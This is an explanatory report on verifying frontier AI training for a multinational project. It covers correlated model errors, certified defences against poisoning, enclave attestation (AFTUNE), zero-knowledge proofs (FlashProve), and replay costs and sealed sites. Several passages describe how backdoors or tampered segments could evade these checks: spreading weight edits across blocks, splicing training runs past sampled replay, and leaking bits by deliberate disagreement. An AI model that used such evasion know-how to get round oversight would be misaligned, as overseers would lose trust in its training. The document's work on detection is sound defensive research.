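Disagreement between the models is much more informative than agreement. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a software project in which a wrong translation had passed its checks. The developers found it only because a second model, which they were trying out to save money, gave a different result.

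Agreement between models is weak evidence because they often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Two models were both wrong on about 5% of questions, which is 7.7 times the 0.64% expected if each had an 8% error rate and their errors were independent.

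The average correlation between these models' errors, ρ, was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues use it to estimate how many independent judges n models are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For three models, this gives 1.4. Changing only the seed helps less than changing the model. Two versions of a small judge trained with different seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different small models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

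This similarity partly helps with catching a backdoor. If models without backdoors usually agree, even when they are wrong, a disagreement caused by a backdoor stands out more. But both models may miss the same subtle security flaw, or may have learned the same backdoor from the same public page. A weaker model from another family makes mistakes that are more independent. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. However, a weaker model may not be capable enough to detect sabotage.

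With enough models, a vote can guarantee mathematically that a limited number of poisoned documents won't change the winning answer. In a method called Deep Partition Aggregation, developers divide the data into separate parts, train one model on each and let the models vote. A poisoned document affects only the model trained on its part, so it can reduce the winning answer's lead by at most two votes. Guaranteeing the result against 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore at least 501 models. Splitting 33 trillion tokens among 501 models would leave each with only about 66 billion.

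This method was designed for classification. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends such guarantees to generated text, including the commands an agent sends to its tools, and reports that they are useful when 0.5% of the data is poisoned. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that voting methods can require thousands of models and thousands of times as much data as training a single model, which makes them infeasible for a frontier project.

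## Can hardware attestation or cryptographic proof replace replay?

Neither hardware attestation nor cryptographic proof can replace replay for a frontier training run yet. Both support the same claim as replay, that the declared computation took place. With attestation, the chip that did the work signs a statement about the program it loaded. With a zero-knowledge proof, the training party supplies a short mathematical proof that anyone can check. Both methods are attractive mainly because the other partners don't need to see the data or the weights.

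### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a chip. The hardware stops every other program on the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing what is inside. Attestation then takes four steps:

1. When a program loads into the enclave, the chip hashes it. This hash is called the measurement.
2. A partner sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old statement.
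3. The chip signs the measurement and the random number with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The partner checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the hash of the program it compiled itself.

Hardware attestation would show that the cluster loaded the program the partners approved. It could also help prevent a program from secretly copying the weights elsewhere while training the model correctly, which replay can't detect. The measurement covers only the program, so the program also has to hash the data it reads and have the chip sign those hashes.

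Attestation doesn't require determinism or a second cluster, but the partners have to collect the evidence during the run. They couldn't attest a suspicious segment two years later, though they could still replay it from its checkpoint. Attestation also wouldn't reveal a faulty chip, because a chip can load the right program and still make arithmetic errors.

Enclaves in ordinary processors are too small and slow for training large models. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, trained an image model entirely inside one. Training took 211 seconds, 31 times as long as the 6.8 seconds it took normally. Their enclave had 16 gigabytes of memory, while the training state of a language model with 8 billion weights takes up about 112 gigabytes when using the Adam optimizer.

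Some newer GPUs have their own enclaves, so the work doesn't have to move to a slower chip. But GPUs exchange gradients at every training step, and they have to encrypt any data that leaves the enclave. Jin and colleagues also say that enclave support is inconsistent across types of AI chip. Nobody seems to have published the cost of running a frontier-scale training cluster this way.

### Why a state may distrust a chip maker's keys

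Anyone with the right signing key could attest that a program ran when it didn't. A government might steal the manufacturer's keys, order the manufacturer to hand them over, or extract a key from a chip in its own data centre. The other partners couldn't tell the false signature from a real one.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that states can't base international verification on any single company's supply chain. They estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install. An open design would reduce dependence on one manufacturer, but it would take longer because states would first have to agree on it.

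### AFTUNE

Jin and colleagues' system, AFTUNE, uses the enclave for checking instead of training. A company fine-tunes a model on ordinary GPUs for a client who supplies the data but isn't allowed to see the weights. Afterwards, an enclave on the company's premises replays parts of the fine-tuning that the client chose and reports only whether they passed.

Since a whole training step may not fit in the enclave, AFTUNE divides the work into blocks, such as four neighbouring layers over eight steps. During training, the company saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends hashes of them to the client. The numbers leaving one block are the same as those entering the next, so if every block is correct, the whole run is correct.

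Fine-tuning took 18% to 36% longer for a model with 8 billion weights and 14% to 32% longer for one with 14 billion, depending on block size. Hashing caused most of the slowdown. With the default block size, the smaller model's record took up 146 gigabytes for only 2,048 training examples.

Checking one of that model's blocks took 48 seconds. By a rough count, the 2,048 examples make 128 blocks, so one enclave would need about 1.7 hours to check a run that took about a minute. Many enclaves can work in parallel without using the GPUs, but checking a frontier run this way would need an enormous number of them.

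The client is therefore likely to check only a sample of blocks, and would probably miss a single false one. Jin and colleagues recommend guarding against backdoors by checking, at every step, the block where the data enter the model. This should reveal undisclosed training examples, but not a direct change to the weights of a later layer.

AFTUNE also accepts near matches, because the enclave and the GPUs round differently. In the tests, planting a backdoor by editing the weights required changes orders of magnitude larger than these rounding differences. A tamperer could still try to spread the change over many blocks.

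In a joint project, AFTUNE would be most useful when a member won't share its weights with the others, for example after post-training a model on its own computers. The other members would still have to trust the processor's maker, which was Intel in these tests.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For training, the statement could be that the training party has a state and a batch that match published hashes, and that one training step turns them into a state that matches another published hash. The proof is much smaller than the weights.

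Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take less work than doing it. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Someone claims that their product, C, has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A checker can pick a random list of numbers, such as r = (1, 2), and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

Here Br is (17, 23), so A(Br) is (63, 143), and Cr is also (63, 143). If someone had changed the 50 in C to 51, Cr would be (63, 145) and the test would fail. For large matrices, this test takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. Proof systems apply related algebra to whole calculations and use commitments to hide the numbers.

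The algebra behind cryptographic proofs requires exact arithmetic, but GPUs round their results. Most proof systems therefore convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs did. This may be acceptable for inference, but small differences grow during training, and the proven calculation would end with different weights from the ones the GPUs produced.

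### Early proofs of training

Researchers have produced cryptographic proofs of training steps only for small models or small parts of large ones. *zkDL* (2023) reports proofs in under a second per step for a network with 10 million weights. Kaizen (2024) took about 15 minutes to prove one step for an image model of the same size. A GPU runs such a step in well under a tenth of a second, so the proof took at least 10,000 times as long. Srivastava and colleagues reported that their replay method, even with its extra precision and rounding record, was 220 times as efficient as such a proof.

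Kaizen can cover a long training run with one short proof. It proves each step and then combines the proofs, so a partner doesn't have to check them one by one (*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, 2025).

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a later system, VeriLoRA, that took about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion weights. It covers only LoRA fine-tuning, not the training of all the weights. They also cite an estimate that proving a full training run would add about 500,000 times the cost of the training itself.

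### FlashProve

Proofs of inference have advanced much further than proofs of training. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, Anthropic's system for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. With such a proof, a user could tell whether a service had secretly substituted a cheaper model or an attacker had altered the text.

The test model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one H100 processes about 110 tokens per second with proving, which takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds without the weights.

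FlashProve doesn't cover gradients or optimizer updates, so it can't show how a model was trained. It could show that the deployed model is the one the partners approved. It might also help with reinforcement learning, where generating text takes most of the compute, by proving that each attempt came from the declared weights. But FlashProve needs about 39 minutes to commit to a model's weights, and reinforcement learning changes them at every step. Committing to a thousand versions would take one machine 27 days, before it proved anything about the generated text.

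Partners who rely on FlashProve have to trust its software instead of a chip maker's keys. Its developers released the code and wrote one of the two checking programs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Pogorelec notes that the developers don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all match.

### A proposal for proving frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only small, randomly chosen parts of a training run:

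1. Before training, the training party publishes hashes of the starting weights, the data and a description of the training step. It also proves one trial step on data the auditor picks at random.
2. During training, the GPUs hash intermediate results from every layer. Devices that belong to the auditor hash the traffic between machines, so that the training party can't invent a record of training that never happened.
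3. The auditor picks a step and some individual numbers within it.
4. The training party reruns that step on its own GPUs and proves that the chosen numbers follow from the committed inputs.

The auditor does not see the data, the weights or the model's design. The proof follows the rounding rules for floating-point numbers, so nobody has to convert the model to whole numbers.

Checking 4,605 random entries of a matrix would almost certainly reveal an error that affected at least 1% of the matrix. But a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns has 268 million entries, so a single wrong entry would have only about a 1 in 58,000 chance of being sampled. The auditor would also have to pick the right step, so the method shares sampled replay's weakness against a small, one-time change.

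Nobody has built such a system, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the extra work during training would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a model with 405 billion weights. Most of that increase comes from making training deterministic, which exact replay also requires. They expect the proofs to cost a fraction of a percent of the training budget and a working prototype to take about three years.

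They name 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass of a network with at least a million weights, which they say nobody has done. *zkDL* had already proved training steps for a network ten times that size, so their claim can be true only of the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use.

That arithmetic may cause more problems than the proposal accounts for. The proposal's checker adds products one at a time and rounds each total to the nearest value. Badash and colleagues found that an H100's matrix unit does neither, so the checker could reject honestly computed results unless it copied the chip's behaviour.

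The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. A joint project might need all three.

### Comparison with replay

| Method | Applies to | Cost | Secrecy | What partners must trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Training | Determinism, plus about one extra run to check everything | Replaying party sees data and weights | Their own chips and software | Tested on fine-tuning steps of models up to 14 billion weights |
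| Attestation of the whole run | Training and inference | 31 times slower in a processor's enclave; unknown for large GPU clusters | Data and weights can stay private | The chip maker's keys and the chip's protections | Not shown for frontier training |
| AFTUNE | Fine-tuning and inference | Fine-tuning of language models 14% to 36% slower, plus checks | Client doesn't see the weights | The processor maker, the sample and the tolerance | Tested on models with 8 and 14 billion weights |
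| FlashProve | Inference only | 72 to 94 times normal inference | Proof reveals no weights | Cryptography and the checking software | Working prototype, 400 billion weights |
| Sampled training proofs | Pretraining only | Estimated 2% to 10% during training, plus proofs | Data, weights and design stay private | Cryptography, network devices and the sample | Not built |

According to *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026), people working on international AI agreements are also increasingly interested in verifying inference by checking that chips run only permitted models, which could support a pause in training. Lui writes that verifying training is arguably more demanding but would let some training continue. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that neither kind of tool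 is ready for use in a treaty.

These methods, like replay, don't show that the inputs were free of tampering. Keeping the data secret can make this problem worse, because partners who never see the data can't search it for poison. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way for a training party to prove that a public filter flagged only a small share of its secret data, but poison that the filter missed would still get through.

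Partners who share their data and weights therefore have little reason to spend resources on secrecy in the main training run. Attestation could still usefully supplement replay, especially if the training and replay chips come from different manufacturers. A tamperer would then need to forge one company's signatures and also get the false result past a replay on another company's chips.

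## How would a multinational project run and pay for replay?

A joint project could replay its whole pretraining run for about as much as it cost to train the model once. That would be about $20 million at recent rental prices for a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, and about $2 billion for the largest runs. Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than money, because every site that replays training needs a copy of the model, which someone could steal.

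### Who owns the cluster and who holds the hashes

If the training party also controls the replay machines, it can make them repeat its tampering. In Forethought's plan for a project with nine founding states, the United States would host half the data centres. If the main run took place in the United States, other members should buy and staff the replay cluster.

Few member countries could replay a very large run themselves. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. The project might have to replay the run in its own data centres outside the United States, which would leave less capacity there for training.

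Every member should receive the hashes directly from the training cluster during the run, because a central office relaying them could alter them. The checkpoints and data are harder to share. If only the training party keeps them, it can claim to have lost a suspicious checkpoint. Giving every member a copy would prevent this, but thieves could then steal one from any of nine sites. A reasonable compromise is to keep one encrypted copy at another member's site and split the key among several members.

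If the partners replay everything, nobody has to choose which segments to replay, but a dishonest member could still report a match without doing the work. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in June 2026, proposes a design that makes this harder. The replaying machine receives the inputs but not the recorded result, and a small, separate device then compares the machine's output with that result.

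To use this idea, a joint project would have to keep each checkpoint's hash secret until the replay ends. The training party could disguise the hash with a secret random number, as Xia and colleagues do with batches, and reveal the number after the replaying party reports its result. The project would also have to assign neighbouring segments to different members, because the checkpoint that starts one segment is the result that replaying the previous segment should produce.

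None of this stops a government from cheating if its own engineer at the training cluster passes it the answers. The partners should therefore use a public random draw to pick some segments for another member to repeat. Repeating a tenth of the segments adds 10% to the cost of the replay.

### What it would cost to replay DeepSeek-V4-Pro

A common rule puts the number of operations in a training run at six times the number of active weights times the number of tokens. For each token, the forward pass uses every active weight in one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as much work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active weights and trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, so the total is

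6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the bf16 format. At 40% of that speed, the run would take about 6.7 million GPU-hours. The true figure could be higher, because the rule leaves out part of the attention calculation and mixture-of-experts models often use chips less efficiently.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October price of $2.74 per GPU-hour for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. The ranges in this table use the first price for the low end and the second for the high end.

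| Share replayed | GPU-hours at normal speed | Cost at normal speed | Cost if the replay is five times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67,000 | $0.18 to $0.24 million | $0.9 to $1.2 million |
| 20% | 1.3 million | $3.7 to $4.8 million | $18 to $24 million |
| All | 6.7 million | $18 to $24 million | $92 to $119 million |

Storage, staff and guards would cost extra. The partners can't simply rent the cheapest chips, because an exact replay with ordinary software needs the same type of chip as the original run used. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts NVIDIA's newer B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100 in bf16, so a full replay on B200s would cost about $29 million.

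The project also pays for any slowdown of the original run. The next table uses the lower H100 price and compares three ways of making the results match.

| Method | Extra cost of the original run | Cost of a full replay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic software on one type of chip, 5% slower | $1 million | $19 million | $20 million |
| Normal original run, with a replay that imitates its chips five times more slowly | None | $92 million | $92 million |
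| The same arithmetic rules on every chip, five times slower | $74 million | $92 million | $166 million |

The second row is optimistic, since existing programs that imitate one chip on another are far more than five times slower.

Slowing the original run also delays the model. On 3,000 H100s, the run would take about 94 days at normal speed and 15 months at a fifth of that speed. A slow replay needn't cause any delay, because the partners can divide its segments among more machines. So if either the original run or the replay has to be much slower, it should be the replay.

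### The largest runs

The *New York Times* put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ calculations, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That is about 100 times as many as for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On the same assumptions, replaying 1% of such a run would cost $19 to $25 million, replaying 20% would cost $380 to $490 million, and replaying all of it $1.9 to $2.5 billion. If replay ran five times slower, a full replay would cost $10 to $12 billion.

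These prices are probably too low for a project of this size. Replaying the whole run in 90 days would take about 320,000 H100s, and renting that many at once would drive up the price.

The partners would also have many more mismatches to investigate. At the rate of silent chip errors found at ByteDance, a run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would have three or four errors. The larger run would have about 365, or four a day, and its replay would have about as many.

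### Replaying during training or afterwards

If the 94-day run is divided into a thousand segments, each takes a little over two hours, so a replay cluster as large as the training cluster could finish a few hours after training does. A cluster of 600 H100s could keep up with training if it replayed a 20% sample of the segments, but it would take 15 months to replay them all.

The partners could instead wait until training ends and rent 30,000 H100s for nine days. This would spare them from running a second cluster for three months, but it would make tampering much more expensive to undo. If a false segment is equally likely to be anywhere in the run, the project would on average have to repeat half the training. That would cost $9 to $12 million and take 47 days for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it would cost about $1 billion for the largest runs. Once the model is finished, the partners would also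 be under more pressure to explain away a mismatch.

Replaying during training is therefore better, even if the replay cluster is too small to keep up. The cluster can work through the remaining segments while the project starts post-training. If one of those segments turns out to be false, the project loses some post-training too.

### What would stop deployment

The members could agree to deploy only weights whose hash matches the one at the end of a fully replayed record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar check, in which a trusted execution environment hashes the weights in use and compares them with the result of a partly re-run training. It estimates that this check is one to four years away and warns that it would be easier to fool without such hardware. Developers often compress a model before deploying it, which changes the hash,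 so the record must also include the compression.

The members also need a rule for mismatches that nobody can explain. A simple majority vote would work poorly under Forethought's plan, because the United States would have 52% of the votes and could excuse a mismatch on its own machines. But if any single member could block deployment, that member could hold up the project by inventing mismatches.

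A better rule would be to block deployment whenever two members independently get the same result and it differs from the record. The project would then retrain from the last checkpoint that everyone accepts. Retraining is cheap if the partners find the mismatch promptly, since one of a thousand segments costs about $20,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $2 million for the largest runs. Forethought's plan could enforce this rule because decrypting the weights requires two thirds of the founders to agree, and they could refuse until the replay is complete.

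Finding out who was responsible can take longer. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what usually causes false alarms. The parties should also agree in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends with a finding of either technical error or malice.

### How replay sites could leak the model

Anyone replaying a segment needs the model's full weights from the start of that segment. At 2 bytes per weight, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3.2 terabytes, which a thief could send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in less than five minutes. Replaying a smaller sample exposes less of the training data, since a site that replays 1% of the run needs only 1% of the documents. It does little to protect the weights, because replaying even one segment near the end of training requires an almost finished model.

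More sites also make a leak more likely. If each site had a 2% chance of leaking the model during the project, one training site and one replay site would have a combined risk of about 4%. With the training site and nine replay sites, the risk would be about 18%.

Replay also conflicts with Forethought's plan to split the weights among the members so that none can take the model for itself. A member that replayed segments in its own data centre would have the whole model, unencrypted. The members would have to either trust each other with the weights or use a replay site that no single member controls.

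### A sealed site that releases only hashes

Cankaya designed such a site for an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. It would work like this:

1. Devices on the network cables copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers and hash it. Both states get the hashes, but the data stay in the data centre.
2. The state checking compliance later picks some of the hashes at random.
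3. The data centre's owner loads the matching data into a sealed room on the same site. The room contains at least three small clusters from different suppliers. The owner trusts one, the other state trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
4. Each cluster repeats the calculation. A result leaves the room only if all three agree, and it can be as short as a list of the hashes that passed.

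Neither state has to trust the other's chips. Both need to trust only simple optical parts, such as glass splitters that copy a signal and links that carry light in only one direction. Inspectors can check these because they contain no computer logic. The owner sees a copy of everything that leaves the room and retransmits it with its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in the timing. A dishonest cluster could still leak one bit at a time by deliberately disagreeing with the others, so the two states have to limit how many faults they will tolerate.

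A joint project could use most of this, but on a much larger scale. Cankaya's room might need only three racks of servers because it checks small samples. Replaying all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training as it happened would take 375 servers with eight H100s each, and three such clusters would cost $55 to $71 million. The partners could save money by running one large cluster and using two small ones to repeat a random sample of its work.

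The site wouldn't need a fast outgoing connection, because a thousand answers of "match" or "no match" would fit on a sheet of paper. Without one, the guards would mainly have to stop people from carrying out storage drives. Cankaya's design includes continuous monitoring of who enters and what equipment they touch, and a way to wipe the machines' memory.

Cankaya warns that secrets could leak from each additional checking site, and that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A single shared site would reduce this risk, but the data centres would have to send it their secrets in encrypted form.

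In a later note, Cankaya calls the design outdated because zero-knowledge proofs look more practical than expected and could make the sealed room unnecessary. This may be true for inference, but not yet for frontier training.

### What carries over from treaty verification

*Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) distinguishes checking a system you control from checking one somebody else runs. The second is harder because the other party may be hiding something. A joint project involves both, since the members control the project together but each depends on machines and staff in other countries.

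Most published designs are for treaties under which one state checks another's data centres. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that an AI agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it. Shavit wanted such checks to be cheap for both sides and unlikely to leak weights, data or settings.

Members of a joint project can make checking easier by sharing data, choosing the same chips and having the training software save a record of what happened, whereas Cankaya has to reconstruct it from network traffic. Reconstruction is easier for inference, where a few hundred chips can work as a separate group. In training, the whole cluster exchanges gradients, so inspectors would have to monitor much busier connections or put one boundary around the entire cluster.

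A joint project can't rely on small samples the way a treaty can, because a backdoor may need only one false segment, whereas a forbidden training run involves a great deal of computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends re-running random parts of a declared workload, but warns that a cheater could join pieces of different training runs and present them as one. Each piece would replay correctly, and only the segment containing the join would be false. The survey therefore favours running tests that need little computing on every segment over relying on a sample. It suggests, for example, checking that the model improves at the rate researchers would expect from its size and data. This could expose a crude forgery but probably not a small backdoor.

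### Is replay worth the cost?

Companies building verification tools tend to see replay as a solvable engineering problem. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, lists training on agreed code and data among the claims that such tools could prove. Amodo is building a pilot system that repeats AI calculations on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including the failures.

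Most of this work so far is about inference. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, organised by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. The recomputation work presented there was about checking a finished model's outputs, and participants named assurance of the training process as a direction for future research. The report describes many of the methods as not yet ready for large-scale use, though participants thought stronger guarantees were becoming technically feasible.

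Su and colleagues, who developed OVIG as an alternative, are more sceptical of exact replay. They write that it is difficult to use with optimised training software and that the necessary changes can raise costs or alter how developers normally train. DeepSeek's deterministic training software is good evidence against their first claim, at least on one type of chip.

Cost is a stronger objection. Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on verification costing less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. A full replay needs about as many chip-hours as the original run, but replaying only a 10% sample would miss a single false segment nine times out of ten.

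Replaying the final run adds proportionally less computing when measured against the whole project. Developers run many experiments before and during a final run, and the partners don't need to replay those. If the final run used a quarter of the project's computing, a full replay would add 25% to the total. But the chips used for replay could instead have trained a larger model, which matters to states that fear falling behind a rival.

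The partners could also spend the money on other defences, such as searching the data for poisoned examples, which takes far less computing. But without a replay, they can't be sure that only the declared data shaped the model.

For a run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, a full replay seems worth the money. About $20 million is little for nine governments that intend to rely on the model, and they would want deterministic software for debugging anyway. At $2 billion, the decision depends on how much they distrust one another and whether they can protect a second site. If they decide against a full replay, they should still make the run deterministic and keep the complete record. They could then replay a suspicious week of training years later, provided someone has kept enough of the original chips.
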